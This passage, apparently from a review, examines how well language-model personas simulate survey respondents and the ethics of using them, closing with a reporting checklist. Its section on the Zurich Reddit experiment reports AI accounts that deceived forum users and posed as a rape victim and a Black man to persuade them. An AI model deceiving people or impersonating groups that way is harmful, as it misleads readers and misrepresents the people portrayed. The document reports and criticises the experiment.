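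Election results provide an independent check on both synthetic data and real polls. In *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight compared both with the results of 14 races. The root mean square error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for averages of real polls published on the same day. With only 14 races, that 1.9-point difference could easily be chance. Senate results are also totals, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't show whether the simulated older, rural or less-educated voters had voted like the real ones.

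## Whether more detailed profiles make personas more faithful

A common reply to these failures is that a one-line persona gives the model too little information, and that a longer, better profile would produce more faithful answers.

### Agents built from real people's interviews

The best evidence that more detailed profiles make personas more faithful comes from simulations of individual real people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. Participants also answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated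 these tasks, which showed how consistent their own responses were.

Claude Opus 5.5 then answered as each participant, using one of five kinds of information. The researchers withheld the participant's answers to the questions being predicted and dropped survey questions that overlapped too closely with the interview. These are the results for the General Social Survey:

| What the model received | Answers predicted correctly |
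|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| *People's own answers two weeks later* | *79.5%* |

The best simulations were right 72.8% of the time, which is 92% of people's own consistency (79.5%). That 92% overstates how well they did, because always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time and would score 75% by the same measure. A more informative result is that the interview and survey answers closed 65% of the gap between accuracy with demographics alone and people's own consistency.

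The gain came from information relevant to the questions, not from length alone. The self-written paragraphs covered people's background and personality but did no better than a list of demographics. The interviews still gave 67.1% when the researchers deleted four-fifths of each transcript, and 68.7% when they replaced it with a summary that removed the person's way of speaking. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

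The added information did not improve predictions in the economic games. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money is at stake.

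Richer information also reduced the exaggeration and flattening described earlier, but did not remove them. The standard deviation of simulated answers was 70% of that of real answers with demographics alone, and 87% with the interview and survey answers. Simulated participants overstated the effects of the five experiments by a median factor of 8.2 with demographics alone and 4.9 with the fuller information.

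### How accuracy changed across groups

Park and colleagues also measured the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups, in percentage points:

| Groups divided by | Demographics | Interview and survey answers | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The smaller gap by education is encouraging, since people with little schooling are one of the groups that short personas seem to represent badly. But more information widened some other gaps in accuracy. The gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and the interview alone widened the gap by race by 1.8 points. The main results include no figures for age or rural residence.

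These agents imitate individuals who agreed to take part and received $60 for the interview and the first round of tasks. The method simulates only people who have been interviewed, so if a researcher interviews 12 older rural residents who are unusual for their group, the simulations will be unusual too. Simulations of real people can also be inaccurate, as Pew found with its digital twins.

The study also shows that demographics such as age, race and schooling reveal little about a person's opinions and cannot replace most of what an interview adds, even when a model has the right training data. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached 75.2% with each person's interview and survey answers, but 62.2% with only their demographics.

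### Better invented people

Two projects from 2026 try to improve personas without interviewing anyone. *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform with about 35,000 invented life stories. A language model that has not been further trained as a chatbot writes them by answering questions from the interview script that Park and colleagues used. A model then reads each story and estimates how likely its narrator is to belong to each age group, political party and so on. Researchers can pick the stories that best fit their target group, and a model answers their survey as each narrator.

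Yu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to test the life stories on 20 questions from three Pew surveys. They measured the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn the simulated distribution into the real one. For the survey on biomedical and food issues, the distance was 0.235 with the better of two demographic prompts and 0.147 to 0.160 with life stories, depending on how they matched the stories to real respondents. The human benchmark was 0.057. Across the three surveys, the stories closed about a third to a half of the gap between the better demographic prompt and the benchmark.

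That is a substantial gain, but the comparison covers the whole population, and a good overall result can hide poor results for particular groups. A model also guesses each narrator's group from the story. It labels a narrator as older because the story sounds like an older person's, so selecting stories by age could bring back the stereotypes the method is meant to avoid.

*MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from published research instead of life stories. GPT-5.2 read the titles and abstracts of 11,638 studies of people and recorded which traits they link to which outcomes. To simulate belief in false headlines, for example, the system finds relevant studies and picks three psychological traits, such as analytical thinking, that they link to both demographics and the outcome. It then draws a value for each trait based on each persona's demographics.

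The results depended on the topic. On false headlines, all three models tested produced scores closer to those of 1,000 real people. With GPT-5.2, the distance between the simulated and real distributions fell from 0.248 with demographics alone to 0.118. On attitudes to AI tools, Ye and colleagues measured agreement with matched real respondents on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.2 scored 0.320 with the method, compared with 0.073 with the best alternative. But on whether governments should reduce income differences, the method was not the best on any measure with GPT-5.2, and results with the other models were mixed.

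Ye and colleagues also tested invented life stories. With two of the three models, predictions about false headlines were less accurate when based on these stories than when based on demographics alone. The stories were built from a list of demographics, whereas those in Anamnesis come first and are given demographic labels afterwards. This may explain the different results, though the tasks and models also differed.

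The link to published research is looser than it sounds, because most abstracts report only the direction of a relationship and GPT-5.2 then estimated its strength. There is also a limit to what the extra traits can add. If D is a real person's demographics, Z the traits drawn for their persona and Y their real answer, then

P(Y | D, Z) = P(Y | D),

because the system draws Z from D without looking at the person. Two real people with identical demographics could receive different levels of analytical thinking, but only by chance. The invented traits can help a model make better use of the demographics it already had, and the results suggest that they sometimes do. They cannot supply what Park and colleagues got from the interviews, which is new information about the person.

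### A budget of one or two traits

Current models may not use all the traits in even a short list. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, asked eight models how 1,000 people with one, two or three specified traits would answer questions from 15 Pew surveys. The traits were age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education. The researchers compared the answers with those of every real group with at least 20 respondents, such as Black Republicans.

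To find out which traits a model had used, they looked at its errors. Here is an invented example for a question about worrying over bills, with errors in percentage points:

| Persona | "A lot" | "A little" | "Not at all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| College graduate | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Both, if the model uses both traits | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Both, as the model answers | +9 | −8 | −1 |

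The last row closely resembles the first, so the model has in effect simulated a person over 65 and ignored the degree.

In 75% to 81% of cases, the errors for a two-trait persona looked more like the errors for one of its traits than like the sum of the errors for both. Noise affects this percentage, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos calculated what it would be under each explanation. For GPT-4o-mini, it would be about 40% if the model always combined both traits and 84% if it always used only one. The actual figure was 78%, close to what one-trait behavior would produce. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to combine the traits made no difference. With three traits, the combination of all three best matched the errors in only 8% to 10% of cases, so most personas behaved as if they had one or two traits.

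In real groups, the effects of different traits on opinion roughly added up. The opinions of Black Republicans, for instance, differ from the national average by roughly the difference for Black people plus the difference for Republicans. The models' answers tended to reflect gender, which was among the weakest influences on real answers, but not race and religion, which were the strongest.

Adding traits therefore did not make the simulations more accurate. The simplest remedy in the study uses no persona and adds up the differences measured in the real survey for each trait separately. With this method, about 6% of respondents would have had to change their answer to match the real two-trait group, compared with 24% in GPT-4o-mini's own simulation. The researchers attribute most of this gap to errors about single traits, so a model that combined its own estimates correctly would still be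 inaccurate.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos also dispute an earlier study's finding that groups with unusual combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans, are the hardest to simulate. Their raw data showed the same pattern, but it disappeared once they allowed for the small number of real respondents in those groups. Their study did not test interviews or life stories, which they acknowledge might work differently. It also did not include rural residence.

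Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested longer descriptions more directly. They started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background. At each step, they averaged the model's internal activations while it answered a set of questions and measured the distance between the personas' averages. In one model, Qwen-72B, the average distance fell from 14.38 to below 6, so the added detail made the personas more alike inside the model. This result alone does not show that the answers also became more alike, because it measures activations rather than behaviour.

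In marketing predictions, personas with only an age and a gender were right 61.8% of the time on average, compared with 52.7% for customer profiles written by a model and 50.7% for profiles defined by experts. An "ideal customer profile" describes the people a company hopes to attract, so it may be a poor guide to everyone who sees an advert. The result still contradicts the assumption that a more detailed profile is always better.

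### One person writing to three people

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that a fixed profile of any length leaves something out, because people behave differently in different situations. They write behaviour as

Y = f(τ, I, X) + ε.

Here τ is what is stable about a person, such as age, habits and values. I is the identity that the context calls up, such as parent, patient or employee, along with its norms. X is the situation itself, and ε is random noise.

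Ruth, an invented 71-year-old, lives outside a small town and can't drive because the road has flooded. She texts her neighbour as a friend: "roads out again can u get my pills". She writes to her doctor as a patient: "Hi Tom, can't make Thursday, creek's up." She writes to the county office as a taxpayer with a complaint: "I am writing for the third time regarding the culvert on Mill Road."

Some of this variation is common to everyone, since most people write more formally to an office than to a neighbour. To isolate the rest, Harry and Feng calculate a residual:

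residual = Y − the person's average − the situation's average + the overall average.

They then split the residual into a part typical of people of the same type and a part specific to the person, which they call Δ. These are invented scores for formality, from 0 to 10:

| | Neighbour | Doctor | County office | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| All residents | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
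| Ruth's residual | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Typical of people like her | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Specific to her (Δ) | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose that "people like Ruth" are older residents who distrust officials. A model given that profile could predict a formality of 5 for the doctor and 8 for the county office. It could not predict Ruth's actual 4 and 9, because the profile leaves out that she went to school with her doctor and has already complained twice.

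### The proof and its two assumptions

The proof starts from the fact that a simulation with a fixed profile depends only on the profile, the situation and random noise. Harry and Feng then make two assumptions:

- The profile contains no information about Δ beyond the person's type and demographics.
- The situation in which a person appears contains no such information either.

(They also need a technical condition, which holds if the profile's author did not have the later situations in mind.) Let R be the residual of the simulated behaviour. Its covariance with Δ, which measures whether the two rise and fall together, has two parts:

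Cov(R, Δ) = E[Cov(R, Δ | type)] + Cov(E[R | type], E[Δ | type]).

The first part is zero because, among people of the same type and demographics, none of the simulation's inputs are related to Δ. The second is zero because Δ averages to zero within each type. Therefore, no model can produce a simulation that tracks how Ruth differs from similar people.

The mathematics is sound, but the result depends mostly on the first assumption. If a profile contains no information about Ruth's particular habits, a model unsurprisingly cannot reproduce them. The claim that richer personas cannot solve the problem therefore holds only when the added detail is uninformative about those habits. Adding "Her doctor is an old classmate" to Ruth's profile would break the assumption and improve the prediction. Harry and Feng accept that a profile built from someone's behaviour in several situations would break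 the assumption, and that the assumption is harder to defend for interview transcripts.

The second assumption is reasonable when researchers assign the situations at random, but weaker when people choose them. Some residents would phone the county office instead of writing, so those who write may be unusually confident writers.

Harry and Feng also prove a version for cases where the assumptions hold only approximately. If the profile leaks at most ε₁ of information about Δ and the situation at most ε₂, then

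|Cov(R, Δ)| ≤ 4M² √[(ε₁ + ε₂) / 2],

where M is the largest possible size of R and Δ. They interpret this to mean that a small leak allows only a small correlation, but the leak has to be very small. The covariance can never exceed M² anyway, so the limit tells us nothing once the total leak reaches 0.125. A single coin flip carries 0.69 on the same scale. A two-hour interview could easily reveal that much about how someone treats officials and friends, so the proof says little about agents like those of Park and colleagues.

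### Could the model work out the missing part?

A model trained on many letters to government offices and texts between friends can adjust Ruth's tone to the situation. It can also predict how older people who distrust officials write. Both are consistent with the proof. But the model can't predict in which direction Ruth differs from others like her unless the profile or the situation contains a clue.

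The same seems true of the alternative that Harry and Feng propose. Their system stores a person's stable traits and a fixed set of possible identities, and a rule picks one identity to suit the situation, using only the situation and the stored information. If the identities count as part of the profile, the design fits their own definition of a fixed-profile system. Listing Ruth's identities separately may help a model use them, but information about how she in particular acts in each one still has to come from her.

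Their experiments do not show a clear advantage for the new design. One experiment used posts by 1,667 Reddit users, each writing in three forums. Stable differences between people accounted for about 1% of the variation in five personality traits among real users, compared with 80% to 91% among simulated users with fixed profiles and 29% among those with the new design. The new design came closer to the human figure, but the comparison is uneven because the human scores come from analysing the words in posts, while the simulated scores are a model's ratings. No design captured what was specific to each person. The correlations with Δ were 0.026 and 0.025 for the two kinds of fixed profile and 0.004 for the new design.

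The other experiment simulated a survey of 829 Black American adults about adverts for a clinical trial. In the real survey, an advert about managing blood pressure did relatively worse with people who either trusted or distrusted the healthcare system than with those in between. Harry and Feng compared the direction of six such effects. A fixed profile got five right, but none after they added one neutral sentence about the advert's theme, so its success was probably an accident of wording. The new design got two right, fewer than the three that guessing would get on average.

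The proof matters most for a simulation meant to copy a particular person, because an invented resident has no real counterpart whose Δ the model could get wrong. A simulated group only needs personal quirks of the right size and kind, which a program could in principle draw at random and keep constant for each persona. But this first requires measuring how much real residents differ in the way they write to a neighbour, a doctor and an office, using messages from the same people to all three. The style profiles that Dou and colleagues drew from real conversations could not provide this measurement, because each came from a single conversation with an AI system.

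## Simulating people instead of asking them: consent, erasure and harm

A persona could match a group's opinions exactly and still be open to objection. Someone who simulates older villagers describes them to others, perhaps to people who make decisions about them, without having spoken to any of them. Evidence about accuracy only partly answers the ethical question of whether this wrongs the villagers.

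### Interviewing a model instead of a person

For *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) recruited 19 qualitative researchers in the United States, 16 of them from universities, who studied subjects such as gig work, remote learning and older adults' use of assistive technology. They asked each to bring an anonymised transcript of a real interview from their own research. Each researcher then spent 30 to 45 minutes interviewing GPT-4-turbo as though it were a participant in the same study, and compared the two interviews.

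The researchers described the person they wanted to interview, and a template prompted the model to imagine being that person and share "lived experiences and anecdotes". They wrote 44 prompts in all and had 179 exchanges with the model, whose answers averaged about 357 words.

Most of them were sceptical at first, but the answers surprised them. Henri (all names are pseudonyms) noticed that the model's output about care homes, including residents' lack of control over their routines, closely matched what older people had told him. Others were impressed by the amount of detail.

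Their doubts returned as the conversations went on. "There's a difference between detail and depth," said Mario. When Nolan gave the model a long description of a participant, it mostly repeated the description. Cameron had the model simulate two students admitted to an Ivy League university. When she specified a low-income Latina from Southeast Texas, the answers focused on what the student's community lacked. When she gave no background, the model described someone with ample resources and a supportive family who mainly struggled with deadlines.

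Kapania and colleagues sort the objections into six:

- The answers lacked the particular people, places and events that make an account concrete.
- It was unclear whose view the model expressed. One simulated worker mixed workers' opinions with benefits that only managers tend to believe in.
- The researcher gained too much influence, by choosing who would answer and how.
- Nobody could consent, refuse or disagree.
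- The views of under-represented communities disappeared behind stereotypes.
- Qualitative research might lose standing if a program appeared to do it faster.

The interviewees have a professional stake in the last objection. They also knew which answers came from the model, so they may have judged those answers more harshly than in a blind comparison. They tested a single model from 2024, so the complaints about shallow answers may no longer apply.

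Henri's example from a care home is harder to dismiss. Occupational therapists there first told him that they try not to separate people with dementia from other residents. On the fourth day, they admitted that they have to separate them during many activities. A model could invent a similar admission, but Henri could not use it to learn what happens in that care home.

### The surrogate effect

Kapania and colleagues interpret their findings through the "surrogate effect", a term from Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora's book *Surrogate Humanity*. Atanasoski and Vora argue that robots and AI are supposed to free people from degrading work by standing in for the workers, while companies hide the human labour that keeps the machines running. A persona similarly stands in for a research participant, which hides the community whose answers it replaces, the people who wrote the training text, and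 the often badly paid workers who labelled data and corrected the model's mistakes.

Despite its name, the surrogate effect is an interpretation, not a measured effect. It is useful mainly as a reminder to ask which people a study has left out.

An earlier paper had examined why researchers want such substitutes. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 13 papers and reports and three commercial products that proposed or tested replacing human participants with language models. Fourteen of the 16 mentioned speed, eight mentioned cost, eight mentioned more diverse data and six mentioned protecting participants from harm. (William Agnew is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent.)

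Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing human participants with even a much better model would conflict with three values: representation, inclusion and understanding. Representation means responding to participants' interests, and inclusion means giving them some power over the work. Understanding depends on the researcher being able to imagine trading places with the person who answered. Simulation also removes people who could withhold data, drop out, complain, or report an unethical study to a regulator or a newspaper.

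Behind these objections are at least four arguments, and they do not stand or fall together.

### Did the writers agree to speak for their group?

The consent argument has three premises:

1. When a model answers as a member of a group, it draws on text that members of the group wrote.
2. They wrote it for other purposes and never agreed to this one.
3. Researchers need people's agreement before using their experiences to speak for their group.

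If all three are true, persona studies use people's words without the permission they need. Kapania and colleagues give the example of workers who discuss on Reddit how to resist an employer. A simulated interview could expose those tactics to people the workers never meant to tell. In a real interview, a person can hold back. Sophia, another researcher interviewed by Kapania's team, spoke with a gig worker who clearly knew more about a sensitive topic than he told her but did not want to discuss it.

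The best reply is that the third premise rules out too much. Researchers often study public posts without asking the writers. According to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, a 2021 study found that only 13.9% of the Reddit research it examined mentioned an ethics board or something similar. Common practice may be wrong, and Kapania and colleagues cite a survey in which many Twitter users said researchers should not use tweets without consent. But if the complaint is about training data, it applies just as much to using the model to correct spelling.

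A narrower version of the argument avoids this reply. A persona turns what some people in the training data wrote into a statement about everyone like them, whereas correcting spelling makes no claim about those people. This version still needs the first premise, which is doubtful for some groups. The comparison of models with real group members suggested that a model's "blind person" comes mainly from what sighted people have written. If so, the complaint is that other people's words have been attributed to blind people, not that blind people's own words have been taken.

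Researchers can also ask for consent, as Park and colleagues did before simulating the people they had interviewed. But those participants could consent only for themselves, and the underlying model was still trained on other people's writing.

### Does simulation displace real participants?

The displacement argument assumes that models are cheaper than human participants and that research sponsors will accept simulated members of a group as a form of inclusion. One proposal in the review by Agnew and colleagues estimated that a model costs about a thirtieth as much as online workers. Several proposals recommended simulating groups that are hard to recruit, and one start-up, Synthetic Users, advertised user research "without the users". If a sponsor can claim to have included older rural people for a few dollars, it has less reason to recruit and pay them. Those people then lose the money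 and the chance to influence the result.

The last step is a prediction, and neither paper measures whether researchers now recruit fewer people. Many people who build simulations also oppose using them to replace participants. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) states that even accurate simulated responses must not replace participants, and *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that models can complement people but not replace them.

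A stronger defence of synthetic personas is that the realistic alternative is sometimes no study at all. Agnew and colleagues accept that lower costs would especially help researchers outside large companies. Personas replace nobody if a small charity cannot afford any interviews, but they may replace ten people if it could have afforded to interview ten, whatever its researchers intended. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) warns that organisations could use simulations to bypass real participants.

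Unlike most criticism of personas, this argument gets stronger as personas improve, because a sponsor is more tempted to replace older participants with a good substitute than with a poor one.

### Can a study of fairness spread a stereotype?

According to the representational argument, persona text often exaggerates a group's traits. When researchers publish it, outsiders may believe the exaggeration and members of the group may feel mocked, even if the researchers meant well. The caricature of Jimmy, the Texan with little schooling, for example, came from a study meant to expose unfair treatment.

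There is some evidence that such portraits bother the people they depict. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups in which 25 people with disabilities discussed AI-generated images. The generators repeatedly produced reductive types, and participants were concerned to see society's stereotypes reproduced. In the interviews by Kapania and colleagues, an interviewee, Laila, called the model's imitation of someone with experiences like hers "creepy and disingenuous". The harm is plausible, but its size is unknown. Neither study examined how older, rural or less-educated people view persona text, or measured whether such text changes what outsiders believe.

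Researchers can defend printing a stereotype on the grounds that they cannot document it without showing it. *Marked Personas*, for instance, had to print the words that models overused for Asian women so that readers could judge the finding. This defence works when a study presents the caricature as the model's mistake, but it is weaker when the caricature is part of the method, as it was with Jimmy, because readers may take the character for a fair sample of the group.

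### Who can correct the portrait?

The authority argument's first premise is that real participants can correct a researcher's assumptions. Daria assumed that ride-hailing apps gave drivers little information, but some drivers told her they got everything they needed about their work history. The model rarely challenged a question unless prompted to. The second premise is that the researcher controls who answers and can rerun a prompt until the reply fits. As Sophia put it, "You get to dictate who you're talking to." The third is that no member of the group sees the portrait before other people rely on it, so the group has no way to correct it.

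Groups' views also change over time, and a model may not reflect the change, a problem Agnew and colleagues call "value lock-in". For example, a model trained on text from before 2018 would not have predicted how social media users' privacy concerns shifted after March of that year. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) repeats the concern, so it has persisted despite newer models.

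Real participants often have little control over how research represents them either. Someone who ticks boxes in a survey usually never sees the report, and an interviewer can quote people selectively. But they still have more control than people who are only simulated, and this matters because even a survey respondent can give an answer the researcher did not expect or want.

Researchers can restore some of this power through member checking, where they show members of the group their findings and revise the findings in response. Kapania and colleagues consider this crucial for anyone who insists on simulating participants, but they warn that reading a bad imitation of one's own life takes time and can be distressing, and that some people may find it hard to object. Agnew and colleagues would also let participants help set a project's agenda and supervise their substitutes.

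Member checking would add useful information. A dozen residents of a small town could probably read 40 simulated letters in an afternoon and point out what seems false. They would be less likely to notice what is missing, such as a complaint that appears in none of the letters.

### Do the benefits survive an inaccurate persona?

Supporters of personas also have ethical reasons for using them, the most serious of which is protecting vulnerable people. One proposal in the review suggested using models to test what to say to someone who is suicidal, which would be unethical to test on real people. Personas could also spare refugees or abuse survivors from describing the same events to one research team after another. Nadia doubted that a model could simulate refugees' experiences, but she saw a use for simulating members of hate groups, because she would not feel safe interviewing real ones.

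Agnew and colleagues point out that inaccurate answers do not undermine this benefit in the way they undermine savings in time and money. A simulation spares people distressing questions even if its answers are wrong, but researchers also need to learn something from the study. If a simulated suicidal person responds well to advice that would harm a real one, the study has only moved the risk from participants to future patients. In Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?*, Matt Hodgkinson, a council member of the Committee on Publication Ethics, called this kind of use "so incredibly risky".

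The second benefit is privacy. Governments and other public institutions have long used synthetic records to release population data without exposing individuals. Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024), in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, explain that researchers normally judge synthetic data by comparing it with the real data it imitates. A persona written from a one-line prompt has no original to compare it with, and it protects privacy only trivially, because it describes no one in particular.

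Personas based on real interviews are more useful but also easier to trace to a person. In *Synonymix*, Chen and Kumar (2026) try to reduce that risk by breaking life stories into facts and themes, replacing details such as "Harvard University" with "University", and assembling new personas from the pieces. They used 30 stories written by a model because they had ethical concerns about using real people's data in an untested system. On average, the story that contributed most to a new persona supplied only 12.9% of it. That is reassuring, but a single unusual fact can still identify someone.

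A profile that gets everything about a participant wrong protects their privacy but is useless for research. A persona should be judged on whether it describes the group accurately without exposing any of its members.

Cheap testing before a human study is the benefit least undermined by inaccurate simulation, because real people still answer afterwards. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a system that creates 50 simulated participants to test an experiment before humans take it. If the researcher sees from their answers that two questions overlap, the problem can be fixed at almost no cost. Some researchers interviewed by Kapania and colleagues also saw this as a possible use, particularly when pilot participants are hard to find.

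Even here, inaccurate personas can give false reassurance. A simulated pilot can find some faults in a questionnaire, but it cannot show that there are none. For example, a fluent model may easily handle the double negative in "Do you oppose not raising the allowance?", even when it plays someone who left school at 15, while many real respondents would stumble over it. Mario also worried that simulated pilots could push a project in a direction that real interviews would not have suggested.

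### The people addressed and the people portrayed

In most persona studies, simulated people talk to researchers or other models, but in an experiment linked to the University of Zurich, they talked to members of the public who did not know they were simulated. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Their announcement, *META* (2025), as copied in the AI Incident Database, lists invented identities including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

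Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed some first-person identity, a category that also includes jobs and experiences. A language model labelled the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed found no systematic errors in the 100 labels they checked.

The people who read and answered the comments have the clearest complaint. The researchers experimented on them without consent and broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. They also used a model to infer some users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts, so the accounts could tailor their arguments. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, argued that the study also harmed the forum, because members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*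 (2025) quotes both her and the researchers, who defended the study by saying that they had reviewed every comment for harm, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

Black men and survivors of sexual assault have a separate complaint, even if they have never visited Reddit. The accounts used the credibility of their experiences to win arguments, and may have left persuaded readers with a false idea of what a Black man or a survivor thinks.

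The experiment deceived its readers and impersonated members of real groups, and either wrong could have occurred without the other. If the accounts had made the same arguments without claiming an identity, they would still have deceived readers, but they would not have impersonated anyone's group. If every reader had agreed in advance to debate invented characters, no one would have been deceived. The portrayal would also have been less harmful, because readers would have known not to treat it as testimony, but survivors would still have had no say in how a program depicted them.

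Ordinary persona studies resemble the second case. The people they portray may have reason to object even though the studies deceive nobody, and a researcher may overlook this by assuming that a study without deception does no wrong.

The researchers eventually apologised. They also decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

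### What ethics boards review

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst describes how an ethics board, which reviews planned research to protect participants, might assess a study without prior consent. The board would ask whether the risks exceed those of daily life, whether another method could answer the question, and whether the knowledge is worth waiving consent. Researchers would also have to tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. For research inside a community, they would need permission from whoever is responsible for it, which on Reddit means the moderators.

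An ethics committee reviewed the Zurich plan in April 2024 and saw the main problem for the forum's users, but did not prevent it. The committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow Reddit's rules, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The university says the lead researcher left in September and began the study only afterwards. The moderators say the team later switched from arguments based on values, which the committee had approved, to personalised ones without consulting it again.

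The people portrayed are harder for a board to protect, because none of Hurst's questions is about them. American federal rules define a human subject, roughly, as a living person whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use. A study in which one model plays 1,000 invented pensioners and another model grades the answers has no human subjects to inform or debrief, so it may not need review. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) argues that traditional review cannot deal with the questions of representation and consent that such simulations raise.

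Even careful researchers work within this gap. Jaidka and Ahmed describe their own analysis as exempt from review because the posts were "non-human" and identified nobody. Their paper discusses the ethics of the original experiment at length, and their reading of the rules is reasonable, but under that reading invented testimony about rape was treated as text that involved no people. In the study of synthetic participants in video research, the board's approval and the consent forms covered the real people who took part. The ethics statement of *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), a persona study with only synthetic responses, concerns the confidentiality of its partners' materials.

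Historians and economists describe groups without asking a review board, and few people would want a board to approve every description, so a gap in review is not necessarily a mistake. Persona studies differ because they can present invented answers as though the group had given them. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines might require researchers to consult communities and disclose AI authorship, and forbid impersonation in forums meant for debate.

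Demographic groups are hard to consult. Researchers can ask a forum's moderators for permission, but nobody is entitled to give it on behalf of everyone over 70 or everyone who left school early. Hurst notes that the rule about asking a community's authorities was originally meant for rural communities. The rule applies when researchers visit a community, which they don't have to do to prompt a model to write as "a person from a small town".

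## What persona studies disclose, and what they should

When neither a review board nor the group it simulates has checked a persona study, readers have to judge it from what the researchers report. Batzner and colleagues examined how much researchers usually report.

Researchers searched major AI and language-technology conferences for papers from January 2023 to April 2025 with the word "persona" in the title or abstract. Two researchers screened the papers independently, leaving out workshop papers, purely conceptual work and studies that tested no existing language model. This left 63 peer-reviewed papers. One researcher drafted a list of questions, and four then tried it on the same few papers and revised it where their answers differed. Two people then coded each paper and settled disagreements by discussion.

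### What the 63 papers report

Only 22 papers (35%) discuss in their main text whether their personas are representative, and 27 (43%) target an undifferentiated "general population". In 38 (60%), the persona interacts with the model in a way that real users probably would not. Almost half reuse an existing collection of personas with few or no changes.

Gender is the most common trait, mentioned in 25 papers, followed by age (19), race or ethnicity (17), political views (16), education (14) and religion (12). Thirty papers mention no demographic trait in their main text. Age appears in 30% of the papers and education in 22%, but a paper can mention a trait without testing its effect. The list of traits does not include place. The closest category, "geographic identity", is the target population in 8% of papers, but the review's example is the population of the United States, which does not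 separate villages from cities.

The 35% counts papers that discuss representativeness, but a paper can do so and still use unrepresentative personas. Some of the papers surveyed never set out to represent a real group, including the 11% that simulate fictional people such as film characters. Excluding that 11% would raise the share to 39% at most. The search also missed studies that use other terms, such as "silicon sample", and those published in political science or marketing journals, so the figures describe only persona research at AI conferences.

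### The checklist and the errors it can expose

Batzner and colleagues turned their coding questions into a checklist for future studies. The right-hand column below gives examples of errors, many based on studies described earlier.

| Part | Question | An error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Is the task clearly defined? | A result on exam questions becomes a claim about "service" |
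| | Which ability does the study test? | A rise in refusals looks like a loss of knowledge |
| | What is the setting? | Researchers apply a result from online shopping to medicine |
| Population | Which group do the personas represent? | "Older" means 55 in one study and 80 in another |
| | Which traits do they have? | An effect of hobbies or dialect passes for an effect of schooling |
| | What form do the personas take? | Replies in Spanish reflect the words "Think of", not the group |
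| Data source | Are the personas new, reused or modified? | Five studies seem to agree because they share one flawed collection |
| | Which existing data do they use? | Nobody can check whom the original data described |
| | How did the researchers make them? | A designer's "rambling" pensioner passes for an observation |
| Ecological validity | Do they match the real mix of users? | Nearly all the personas do what a third of the group does |
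| | What evidence supports them? | Bad spelling stands in for little schooling because it seems plausible |
| | Would people use the system this way? | Users announce their age and education in every chat |
| Reproducibility | Is the code public? | A result depends on the order of facts in the profile |
| | Is the full set of personas public? | A few varied examples hide 64 men called Arthur |
| | Could someone else repeat the study? | An unreported model update explains the result |
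| Generalisability | Is there a comparison with other methods and groups? | Any biography lowers the score, whatever the person's schooling |
| | Who paid? | A company that sells human panels tests their cheaper rival |
| | Do the researchers discuss ethics? | They use people's messages without asking |
| | Where do the researchers work? | Nobody on the team knows the dialect they are imitating |
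| | Do they describe how their own background may matter? | City dwellers' assumptions about villages go unexamined |
| | Do they state the limits of their personas? | A result about invented users becomes a headline about real ones |

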